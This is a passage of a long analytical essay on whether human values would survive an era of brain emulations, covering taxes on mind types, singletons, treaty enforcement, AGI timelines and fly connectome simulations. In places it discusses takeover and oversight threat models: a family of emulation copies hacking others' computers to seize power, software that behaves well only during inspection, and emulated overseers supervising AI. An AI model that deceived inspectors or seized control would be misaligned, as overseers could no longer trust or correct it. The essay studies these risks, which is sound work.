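Suppose each of the million values the survival of eudaemonic life at $1,000, and that preserving it would cost $100 million. If everyone paid $100, everyone would be $900 better off. But if each $100 raises the chance of success by only one in a million, a contributor gets back a tenth of a cent in expected benefit. Everyone therefore has a reason to keep their $100, and no money is raised.

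Large families of copies would reduce this problem if their members acted together. In the example, a family of more than 100,000 of the million people would gain by paying its members' share even if nobody else contributed. Shulman's superorganisms might reach that size, though they might not value eudaemonic life.

The public-good argument also applies only to the existence of eudaemonic life in general. An emulation that wants to hear music itself can pay for it and get the whole benefit. If enough such emulations owned secure hardware and kept their tastes, eudaemonic life would survive even if nobody paid to preserve it for others. Bostrom's first two doubts therefore point to more direct threats to its survival than the third does.

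### Taxing one type to support another

Bostrom rejects a main strategy of preventing dangerous types of mind from appearing. Error-checked copying would not stop minds from changing as they learned or enhanced themselves, and preventing such changes might require a static society in which nobody could experiment. Prevention would also come too late if, as he assumes, some people alive today would give up leisure in order to multiply.

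He prefers to change which types succeed. If governments banned outsourcing, they would lose its benefits even where it is most useful. Taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds would preserve more of those benefits, because firms would keep outsourcing where it brought the greatest returns. He wants to stop non-eudaemonic agents from taking over the resources that eudaemonic agents need, but not to eliminate them, since many would be harmless or useful.

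The earlier example of near-subsistence pay shows how such a tax could work. A driven emulation had a surplus of 0.05 to spend on copying, while a music lover had 0.04 left after paying for music. If the two types are equally common, the government can tax each driven emulation 0.005 and give the money to the music lovers, leaving both types with 0.045 for copying, so neither outgrows the other. If music lovers make up only 1 per cent of the population, a tax of 0.0001 is enough, because 99 taxpayers support each recipient.

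A country that did this would still have to compete with its neighbours. If half its population loved music, it would spend an average of 0.045 per emulation on copying, while a neighbour with no music lovers spent 0.05, so the country's economy would grow about a tenth more slowly. Over the 166 doublings available in the earlier example, its size relative to its neighbour would fall by a factor of about 100,000.

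Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. Without one, selection would continue through competition between countries, and those that subsidised eudaemonic life would eventually shrink, disappear or abandon the policy. They might abandon it early if they foresaw this. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could survive without being as productive as possible.

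This reasoning holds only if eudaemonic life lowers a country's total output. If Hanson is right that leisure and friendship make workers more productive, a single country could support both and prosper. The reasoning also requires that a more productive neighbour can eventually take what a less productive country has, or at least acquire the remaining unclaimed resources first.

Bostrom uses "singleton" to cover a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or a widely shared moral code with some means of enforcement. A singleton could do very little most of the time and allow experiments, as long as it could step in if one went wrong. Before sending out colonists, it could develop ways to make them and their descendants want to obey its basic laws.

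A singleton might also emerge from conflict. Bostrom thinks a war over resources would probably involve shifting alliances, with eudaemonic agents on several sides. If mind-scanning let allies bind themselves permanently, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a place in the winning coalition and stay secure from then on. Eudaemonic life might then survive even after property law had broken down. But the war would waste resources and could kill everyone, so he thinks it would be better to form a lasting alliance without fighting.

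### The danger of a permanent ruler

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make matters worse by increasing the risk that "an oppressive regime could become global and permanent". A government that taxed driven emulations to support music lovers could use the same power to make music lovers fund its police. In the market, a eudaemonic emulation might survive by owning its hardware. A hostile singleton could confiscate that hardware, and the emulation would have no other country to flee to.

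Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* cites an essay by Caplan on why global totalitarianism might last. The rulers would see no freer country with a better way of life. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation would help them because forbidding all change is simpler than working out which changes threaten the regime.

Even a world government that had ended competition at home might eventually face competitors from outside. In a 2022 post that *Our Future* reprints, Hanson considers what would happen if our descendants met expanding alien civilisations, which he estimates might happen in about a billion years. A civilisation that feared such a meeting might tax its interior heavily and move vast resources to its borders. If both sides prepared equally well, most of those resources might go to waste. This would require several conditions,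 including cheap and fast transport of military resources and only a modest advantage for defenders.

### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi asks whether humanity will choose its future at all, which is a broader question than Bostrom's. In what he calls an evolutionary future, competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. He argues that any one of a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could prevent such a future.

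A world government could forbid practices that were profitable but unwanted. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, which might suggest that a world state comes next. Even a world state that lasted a million years would cover only a small fraction of the time Earth could support life.

Countries might form a world government voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar leap could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. In Hanson's emulation economy, a country that began with 15 per cent and doubled its output every month would pass 95 per cent within seven months if output elsewhere did not grow. If several countries adopted emulations at about the same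 time, none might gain such a lead.

Multilateral coordination would let separate powers agree on limits without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, protected their fish stocks by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They monitored one another and needed no outside authority to enforce the rules. Countries also cooperated successfully to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

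Agreements between rivals often fail because each side hides its strength or cannot commit to keeping its promises. Assadi suggests that better lie detection might help with hidden information. Parties could place large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. Emulations might find it easier than humans to open their minds to inspection.

But technology could also make cheating easier. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for a device meant to verify nuclear disarmament. The winning program worked properly in tests but later accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would have let a country keep more weapons than it had declared. An inspector looking for forbidden emulations would face a similar problem, because the owner could supply software that behaved well only during the inspection.

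Prosperity might also encourage cooperation. People usually value an extra dollar less as they become richer, so wealthy parties may see little reason to risk a war. Assadi warns that this depends on present human psychology. In an emulation economy it would also depend on who was rich. Workers at subsistence wages would still value every extra dollar highly, and families that wanted as many copies as possible would always want more money.

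The remaining condition, a strong defensive advantage, would let a community ignore its competitors. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, who could remain hunter-gatherers because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. The expansion of the universe might eventually put groups of galaxies out of competitors' reach too, if their owners were willing to wait.

Assadi departs most from Bostrom on defence. Bostrom counts stable alliances as singletons, so a lasting multilateral agreement could be one. A eudaemonic country with secure borders would not be a singleton, but it could survive even if its neighbours grew a million times larger. Its share of all wealth would still shrink, so defence would preserve some value but not much of what was possible.

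### A lower bound on an unchosen future

Assadi shows how to turn the three conditions into a minimum probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance that no world government will exist, a 0.6 chance that strong multilateral coordination will be absent if there is no world government, and a 0.5 chance that defence will lack a strong advantage if both are absent. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Assadi uses these numbers only as an illustration and does not argue for any particular estimate.

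The figure of 0.15 is a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future only if such a future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. It might not be, because competition could favour a future that people would have chosen anyway, for instance if human-like minds remained the most productive. A 20 per cent chance of that when all three conditions were absent would lower the bound to 0.12. On its own, a 10 per cent chance of earlier extinction would lower the bound from 0.15 to 0.135.

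The true probability could be much higher than the bound, because humanity could meet one of the conditions and still choose badly or not choose at all. A world government might not restrict competition, and a treaty might collapse after a thousand years.

Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one condition will hold. That is correct, but they needn't be nearly certain of any particular condition. Someone who gives each condition a four-in-five chance of holding if the earlier ones fail should put the chance of an evolutionary future at no more than 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. If they likewise give each only a one-in-five chance, the limit is 0.512. An evolutionary future might still contain many good lives, so neither figure is the chance of losing everything of value.

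Assadi is cautious about trying to bring about the conditions. If competition shapes history more than anyone's decisions do, a deliberate effort to stop it may not achieve much. He thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, which risks tyranny.

### Letting small violations go

Coordination would be easier if it did not have to be perfect. Peter McCluskey argues on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that a world with no singleton, or only a weak one, could tolerate some emulations that broke global agreements. He points out that punishing drunk drivers works better than outlawing alcohol, and that most large companies survive with some unproductive workers. Emulations might let violators control 1 or 2 per cent of the universe and suppress them only if they became abundant. They might also leave a planet free to run any software and inspect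 only the information that left it.

Whether this would work depends on how quickly violators multiply. The table shows how long they would take to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half if they doubled every month and law-abiding emulations multiplied more slowly.

| How much more slowly law-abiding emulations grow | Doublings by the violators | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 663 | 55 years |
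| 10 per cent | 66 | 5½ years |
| 50 per cent | 13 | 13 months |
| 100 per cent (no growth) | 6.6 | 7 months |

In the first case, the universe would run out of atoms before the violators reached half. McCluskey expects that most changes to existing emulations would make them only slightly more efficient, so the fastest emulations would have plenty of time to react. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience the 5½ years in the second case as 5,500 years.

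The plan fails if uploading removes what matters, such as consciousness. The violators would then be the emulations, competing against biological humans who could not double their numbers every month. McCluskey doubts that anyone could stop such emulations once they made up 1 per cent of the population, and thinks strict enforcement would have to start early. Governments could regulate specialised scanning equipment at first, but he expects ordinary people could eventually make it at home. He thinks the first emulations would probably keep what matters, so he sees no good reason to support such restrictions.

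Detection would also be difficult. An authority would have to inspect almost any program and understand it well enough to stop its owner from hiding what had been left out. McCluskey finds the record of computer security discouraging for anyone who needs an absolute guarantee. He argues that global agreements succeed when people agree on what they value and how to measure it, and when enforcement costs little compared with the gains from cheating. He thinks the agreement on CFCs worked well. Consciousness would be much harder to measure than those gases, and he regards the results of efforts to limit carbon emissions, nuclear proliferation and steroids in sport as inconclusive.

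People might also disagree about what to protect. If one group cared about consciousness and another about humour, each might regard the other's efficient workers as violators, and whichever group grew faster could eventually dominate. The plan could also fail without a dispute if every emulation replaced a little more of its mind each year. The enforcers would be changing along with everyone else, so there would be no deviant 1 per cent to suppress.

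McCluskey accepts that late enforcement might require punishments that use relatively large amounts of resources. Each law-abiding community would prefer the others to provide those resources, so punishment is itself a public good. Enforcement could also be difficult whether attack or defence is stronger. Strong defence would let a small eudaemonic community hold out against the rest of the universe, but it would do the same for a planet of violators. If attack were strong, the law-abiding majority could remove the violators, but the violators might strike first.

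## Whether an age of emulations would come first, and last

Any authority that tried to hold back dangerous kinds of emulation would also have to deal with artificial minds not copied from brains. Many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, by writing and training programs instead of scanning people. If they succeed, AGI might do an emulation's job for less money.

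Several of the protections above depend on human-like minds staying in charge. An emulation that inherits a kind person's values can protect them only while it has some power, and employers will pay for a mind with all its faculties only while nothing cheaper can do the work. Hanson told Horgan that the age of emulations ends when the economy changes again to "something new, I know not what". According to AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*, Bostrom expects a second transition, from emulations to fully synthetic AI, because synthetic minds would be more efficient.

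### Why emulation would not be a resting point

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that whole brain emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design an AGI, emulations of them can design one faster. An emulation era would therefore end either in AGI or in a permanent halt to research, which would presumably require a worldwide authority, or what Bostrom calls a singleton.

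Editing emulated brains could end the age of emulations even if nobody designed an AGI. Owners could try variations in an emulation's biology or education and copy any that worked across all their hardware, even though the brain did not evolve in modules that engineers could upgrade one at a time. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". An owner who kept whichever changes raised test scores might not notice their other effects.

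A single family of copies could also take over, by outcompeting everyone else or hacking their computers, and might then use its power to invent a more powerful AI. If no family took over, competition could wear away human values in the ways Bostrom describes.

Salamon names four outcomes that would be stable once reached: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion under human control, and one outside it. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. Since the present world is unstable, as a period of emulation would be, she asks whether emulation would make the good outcomes more likely than they already are.

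Some readers of Hanson's book thought that AGI would appear only hours after the first emulations, which would make the age of emulations too short to be worth studying. Hanson replies in *Researcher returns diminish*. He estimates that, at past rates of progress, AI built by the usual methods needs about three more centuries to match people, or twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every fifteen years. If emulations arrive halfway through that period, ten doublings remain, which an emulation economy that doubled monthly would complete in ten months. Hanson expects a typical emulation to experience at least a century during each doubling, so the age would feel at least a thousand years long to its inhabitants.

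Hanson's critics imagine a million excellent AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a human. Progress would then be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson answers that such a workforce would cost as much to run as a trillion emulations at human speed, so the economy would first have to grow enormously. He adds that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, and that where economists have measured it, progress looks more like the square root of research effort. The point about cost is stronger, because even with a square root, that hundred-billionfold effort would complete three centuries of work in about eight hours.

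Hanson's ten-month figure also depends on how far other AI has come when emulations appear. If it had already come 90 per cent of the way, only two doublings would remain, and the age would last two months. In either case, biological humans would have very little time to pass laws. To protect anything for long, emulations would have to set up arrangements that still worked after they had lost power.

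### What a head start would buy

Salamon nevertheless thinks emulation would probably improve the odds. In a race to build AI, each competitor is tempted to skip safety work to save time. She points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. A developer with a similar lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run emulations at a thousand times human speed, would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

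Emulations might also be better placed to supervise AI experiments. Faster computers ordinarily make AI harder to oversee, because a program can do more in the time its human overseer takes to think. An emulated overseer would speed up along with the program. Salamon suggests that emulations might also think more about the long term, since they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical change. People already know roughly what humans are like, so they could prepare safety measures for emulations in advance. Developers could test emulations repeatedly, as in Shulman's superorganisms, and fit each one into a tightly controlled role. Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent this, and Bradley and Saad's account of Emma shows why those objections should be taken seriously.

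The 4,000-year example assumes that the rival stays at human speed throughout. If spies stole the software after a month and the rival had its own hardware, the leader would have had about 83 subjective years alone. The leader would also have to spend its time on safety, even though the same researchers could build an AGI much sooner. And no human institution has pursued one project for 4,000 years. Hanson thought emulations might lose the ability to learn after a few centuries or millennia. If so, the project would need fresh copies of its staff, who would have to relearn everything their predecessors had discovered.

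Hardware is a more immediate obstacle. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, a memo from 2026, estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. It also estimates that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that would be enough to run 2,000 emulations at human speed, or only two at a thousand times human speed if the hardware needed rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes. Salamon's example assumes plentiful hardware, which a developer several decades from now might have.

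She is least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs fast computers, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She thinks the neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could help. But progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

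### Parts of a brain before a person

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, turns this worry into an argument against the whole field. It accepts that a finished human emulation would be extremely useful, because it would amount to an AGI with human values. Its objection is to what researchers would produce on the way:

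1. An emulation has to reproduce many separate features of the brain, and some are much harder to measure and model than others.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to emulate important parts of a brain long before they can emulate a person.
3. AI companies are well equipped to turn those parts into more capable systems.
4. Such systems would have some of the brain's abilities without the rest of what makes humans humane.

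On this view, solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be quite bad, and a typical research programme will end in that range. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants data that will help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

A project could try to keep its results secret until it had a complete emulation, but according to the essay, so large an effort would probably leak. Researchers could also use machine learning to fill in whatever they failed to measure, which would make the model more capable but no more human. It might match a person closely for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge as it applied learning rules that no human brain uses.

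Koene, who founded Carboncopies, had discussed the same danger with Sandberg at a workshop in March 2019. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that they concluded emulation research would not necessarily reveal much that AI developers could use. An emulation project needs to reproduce what individual neurons do, and could succeed without discovering the algorithms those neurons carry out together. The 2008 roadmap relied on the same distinction.

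The reply works only if copying without understanding is practical. A commenter on the net-harm essay argues that it isn't, because even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in its circuits. Programmers run old games by understanding their logic, and brain modellers will need similar shortcuts. Learning is the hardest case. A model whose connections never change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. To learn as people do, a model would have to contain the rules of human learning, which are what a developer of brain-like AI would want.

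Koene seems less sure of the separation than he was in 2019. In a 2024 article for Carboncopies, he suggests that if enlarging present AI systems proves too expensive, AGI may depend on insights "that may very well have to come from the human brain". He gives this as a reason to work on emulation now.

The same commenter agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete emulation, but he defends mapping the brain's wiring, which those projects would need. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which laboratories can already study in small samples, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about it. Human drives such as compassion depend on thousands of distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain, and scientists characterise only about ten of these a year. A complete map could speed up that work and help developers give an AI good motives.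 The essayist replies that many people have justified risky AI research by promising gains in safety, with bad results, and that funders have been unable to tell which promises were sound.

The research's harm also depends on its scale. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. This suggests that small projects are nearly harmless, but it is weaker evidence about a project large enough to succeed. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the budget threshold for mapping the wiring of one human brain at $100 billion. The one-day estimate would also be too low if brain-like methods turned out to be what AI still lacks. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from such methods and not from language models.

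Partial emulations could cause trouble even if AI companies ignored them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, told the 2019 workshop that there might be very capable emulations that are not quite human. If giving up part of its humanity made an emulation more effective, progress in emulation alone could set off a runaway increase in ability. Tallinn also doubted that uploading could help people keep up with AI, and compared it to helping horses compete with cars.

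### Three conditions from the 2023 workshop

In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to consider whether faster progress on emulation could make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists three conditions for this strategy. AGI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that effort must not create other risks or ethical problems.

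The participants thought emulations could oversee AI systems, give feedback during their training, and might help solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. But they also feared that a better understanding of human thought could speed up AI development. Earlier debates on this point had not reached a consensus, according to the report. In an informal survey, views on when AGI would arrive varied widely, with a trend towards taking short timelines seriously.

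Their estimates for emulation varied just as widely. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years and thought a scan could cost less than $100 million, a thousandth of the threshold in the 2025 report. Jacob Cannell argued that emulations would have to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable. Lisa Thiergart, who works on alignment, thought emulation might help with it, but she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She also warned that regulatory and moral obstacles could slow progress on alignment.

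The participants broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed updating, but did not endorse emulation as a route to safe AI. The group they voted most promising won $3,000 to compare methods of imaging brains. Sixty experts continued the discussion in Berkeley a year later, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment*.

### Which looks likely to come first

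As of late 2026, the workshop's first condition looks hard to meet. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* reports that experts expect human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, while its author expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on emulation, while AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Researchers have not yet faithfully emulated even a worm's brain.

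Hanson disagrees about the order. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that as of 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before other cheap AGI. It also gives Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 for emulation, and says many researchers expect AGI before 2050 or even 2030. If Sandberg and those researchers are right, AGI will arrive more than a decade before emulation.

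Hanson bases his forecast on past rates of progress, and he remembers earlier AI demonstrations that impressed people as much as recent ones. That comparison is weaker now that AI systems do paid work on a large scale, and one reader has commented under *Researcher returns diminish* that the post "has aged badly". Hanson could still be right if the remaining skills are far harder to automate than those already automated. But a protection that requires emulations to come first now depends on a forecast that only a minority share.

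AGI might speed up emulation, but the 2026 memo estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least about a year. Researchers would first have to work out how neurons change during learning, then test the whole process on mice before they risked destroying a human brain in a scan. A one-year scan might require 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand laboratory workers. A superintelligent planner could remove delays in analysis and design, but tissue would still take weeks to prepare.

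### Emulations in a world that AI already runs

If emulations arrived after AGI, employers would have little use for them, because an AI system designed for a job would probably do it more cheaply than a model of an entire brain. The economic argument for a floor on value would then lose its first premise, that the economy needs human-like minds. Billions of emulated workers, whether poor but contented or miserable, would never exist, because nobody could make money by running them. A thief could still copy and torment a stolen emulation.

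Hanson's suggestion that human minds could survive as legacy systems would offer little protection either. If AI systems were already managing firms and resolving disputes, human institutions would have begun to adapt to AI, and an emulation would be a newcomer with no established role.

The emulations would still have human values, and their lives could be good if they were conscious. But they would have to persuade the AI systems in charge, or the people who controlled them, to act on those values. The 2026 memo mentions that emulations might take part in a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully about its future before making irreversible choices. They could contribute only if somebody more powerful arranged it and took their advice.

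Other arguments would still hold because they don't depend on emulations. Christiano's argument about patient minds applies to any machine intelligence that can keep its goals, and the limits on space travel apply to any colonist. But both would now be reasons to expect the AI systems' goals to last, whatever those goals were. If developers had given the systems good goals, a future with very few emulations could still be excellent. A superintelligent machine could also administer Bostrom's tax and subsidy, but only if it cared about eudaemonic life.

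Property law might protect emulations as well as biological humans, since both would live on what they owned. Hanson's case for shared law was originally about robots of any kind, so it would still apply to AI systems that relied on human courts. But those systems would have less reason than emulations to respect human property, because they might never expect to retire and would not see biological humans as their ancestors.

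If the courts did keep working, people could eventually afford to run emulations that never earned a wage. The hardware to run one emulation might now cost as much as 20,000 H100 chips. If the price of computing halved every two years, then in thirty years that hardware would cost less than a single H100 does today. A family with some savings might then keep an emulated grandmother running, even if AI systems did all the work.

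People would also have some bargaining power as long as AI systems needed them to run power stations and chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long that will be. Cotra, who works at METR, which measures AI capabilities, thinks AI that could sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while Lee, a journalist, thinks it might never happen. If it never happens, AI would always have a reason to keep some human workers alive, but it would not need to keep any emulations running.

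## What evidence could bear on the question

Nobody can yet observe an emulated person, but researchers can test some of the disputed premises on animals, and historical evidence bears on others. In 2026, several groups ran the wiring of a fruit fly's nervous system in a simulated body. Their results bear on whether a scan would capture what an animal wants and whether parts of a brain can work separately.

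### From worms to flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Yet according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models of the worm still reproduce only basic behaviour, such as a realistic zigzag crawl. One problem is that, as Mandelbaum pointed out, a wiring map omits chemical signalling. When experimenters activated single neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

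Modellers can also predict behaviour without reproducing the wiring. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model, fitted to recordings of worms, that predicts a worm's movements from neural activity left out of the fitting. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model is a simulation because it matches the movements without reproducing what causes them.

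An adult fruit fly has about 160,000 neurons, and researchers have mapped the whole brain and nerve cord of one female and one male. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the female's map into a simulated network. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when its charge crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. They took the other settings from an earlier fly model and did not train the network.

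The researchers first stimulated 15 pathways in the model whose roles biologists know from live flies. They had written down beforehand what would count as success, and seven pathways passed. For instance, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed this response. Some of the failures show what the map leaves out. In a live fly, the escape neuron triggers a jump partly through an electrical connection, which the map does not record. The model's signal got through only after the researchers added that connection by hand.

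Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random inputs, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources behind walls. With the measured wiring, the flies reached 95 per cent of the sources on average. After the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, the flies reached only 18 per cent. The researchers concluded that navigation needs the measured wiring.

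### What the network contributed

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this experiment and traced the navigation to a hand-written rule that compared the odour on the fly's two sides and turned the fly accordingly. The network contributed only one number to the rule, the valence, which set whether the fly turned towards or away from the odour, and how strongly. When Muñoz Arias switched the rule off, the fly found 1.9 of the 32 sources, no better than a random walk. When he restored the rule and fixed the valence at +1, the fly found 23.5 sources with the intact network, 22.9 with a shuffled one, and 24.8 with one that lacked its centre for learning about odours.

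His rebuild did not reproduce the original exactly, as its intact fly found 22.8 sources rather than 30.25. But Minnick and colleagues had run a similar check in a smaller arena. Flies without the learning centre found none of the three sources, then found all three once the researchers fixed the valence. Minnick and colleagues accept that this does not show that the wiring computes the turn, since the researchers' rule steered the fly once the wiring had determined whether it would approach an odour.

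Muñoz Arias also tested what both maps could do without such help. Both networks extended the fly's mouthparts to sugar in every run and made a leg resist when pushed. Neither could hold the body upright, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air, where the fly tipped over within a quarter of a second. He suggests several possible reasons. Synapse counts may be a poor guide to the strength of a connection, the map leaves out chemical modulation and most electrical connections, and the simulated body may differ from a real one.

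Engineers can hide such gaps by adding trained parts. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating. According to Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a few hand-picked neurons steered controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, and the result should not be treated as proof that structure alone is enough. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused the company of misleading conduct. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after the announcement, another group used a network based on a worm's wiring to drive a virtual fly's body.

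Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a copy has the original's mind. Shuffling the wiring is a better test, since behaviour that survives the shuffle cannot have depended on the wiring's details. But if the behaviour disappears, it may have needed only a single number from the wiring, as in the odour experiment.

### Copying one particular animal

The inheritance argument requires a scan to capture what one individual wants, which is more than making a network behave like a typical fly. Neither of these studies compares its network with the behaviour of the fly that supplied the map. The male's network backed away from a touch on the antenna and signalled take-off when a dark disc loomed, while the female's did neither. But Muñoz Arias attributes some of the differences between the networks to gaps in the data, such as the female's incomplete left visual system, and comparing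 one animal of each sex cannot separate the effects of sex from individual variation.

A stronger test would be to teach an animal something before scanning it. Researchers could train a fly to avoid an odour, map its nervous system, and check whether a network built from that map avoids the odour when networks built from untrained flies do not. Success would be direct evidence that a scan can capture an acquired preference. If the network behaved like a normal fly but did not avoid the odour, early human emulations might likewise be competent people without the scanned person's particular attachments.

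A network could also start with the right preferences and then learn incorrectly. Minnick and colleagues trained their simulated flies by weakening certain synapses whenever a punishment signal accompanied an odour. Before training, all 20 flies reached the source of the odour, and afterwards none did. But punishment without an odour had the same effect. About two-thirds of the cells that should have identified the odour were firing whether or not it was present, whereas in live flies only 5 to 10 per cent respond to a given odour. The researchers had to cut the strength of one class of connection to 15 per cent before the flies learned to avoid an odour only if it had accompanied punishment.

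A similar fault in a human emulation could cause value drift that looked like ordinary learning. Testers who examined the emulation only on its first day would miss this drift, so they would have to compare how copies and originals change over weeks or years. The comparison would be quicker with short-lived animals.

### Whether parts of a brain work alone

Bostrom's outsourcing scenario requires minds to separate into useful modules, and Hanson's package argument predicts that they mostly will not. In one respect, the simulated fly's learning centre separated easily from the rest of its brain. When Minnick and colleagues removed it, the fly stopped approaching odours but still walked and avoided walls. Removing the same number of neurons at random harmed its search for odours less but its walking more. When the researchers replaced the centre's output with a fixed number, the fly foraged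 as successfully as before.

The outsourcing was incomplete because the substitute, a fixed number, could not learn. A fly that relied on it would go on approaching an odour that had come to signal danger. Removing the centre also reduced the activity of a steering neuron, and the number did not restore it. By design, the rule let the centre affect turns towards odours only through its valence, a restriction that a live fly's brain does not have.

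The map gives other reasons to think that some functions are separable. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome*, the paper that introduced the female's map, reports that neurons controlling one part of the body respond mainly to sensory signals from that part. Longer circuits connect these local loops. When Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with motors or other devices, the leg reflex survived in 39 of 40 set-ups. It failed in the set-up where one joint on each leg had a motor and the others had muscles. The reflex survived with motors on every joint, so he suspects a mismatch between neighbouring parts, the sort of problem Hanson's argument predicts.

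Other results show how much some parts depend on the rest. Minnick and colleagues' fly still found an average of 2.5 of the three sources after a random fifth of its neurons were removed, but it found none after the 1 per cent with the most synapses were removed. The second removal also nearly stopped its legs, so it does not show which neurons are needed specifically for navigation. Eon Systems says that a fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and that many of them recruit others rather than acting independently.

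None of this tests the human faculties that Hanson considers most tangled, such as attention, long-term memory and self-reflection. Evidence from mice would be more relevant, but the largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. If researchers eventually mapped two whole mouse brains, they could build a model of each, give one the other's memory system and see how much retraining it needed. Success after little retraining would support Bostrom, while failures in apparently unrelated abilities would support Hanson.

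Much larger simulations already exist, but they mainly test computers. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and a human-scale model of 86 billion neurons running on 14,012 graphics processors. No one has a complete wiring map of either brain, so these models cannot be copies of individuals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* rates 12 landmark simulations and finds them strong on connectivity but weak on checks against behaviour.

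The behaviour of even a perfect mouse emulation would not show whether it felt anything. Functionalists and biological theorists could both expect it to run from a cat, so its running would favour neither view. Studies of people would be more useful, because people can report when they become conscious of a stimulus and researchers can look for the physical differences in their brains. If consciousness consistently accompanied some property that ordinary computers lack, we should be less confident that emulations would be conscious.

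### What survivors can learn from their own history

Bostrom distrusts life's record of success partly because observers can see only the kinds of history that produce observers, so they would see such a record even if success was unlikely. He calls this an observation selection effect.

Suppose that life produces intelligent observers on either 900 or one of every 1,000 planets where it begins, and that the two figures start out equally likely. An outsider who picked one of these planets at random and found that it had produced observers should favour the higher figure by 900 to 1. But a person born on such a planet would find that life there had survived long enough to produce observers, whichever figure was correct. By Bostrom's reasoning, she should therefore still consider the two figures equally likely.

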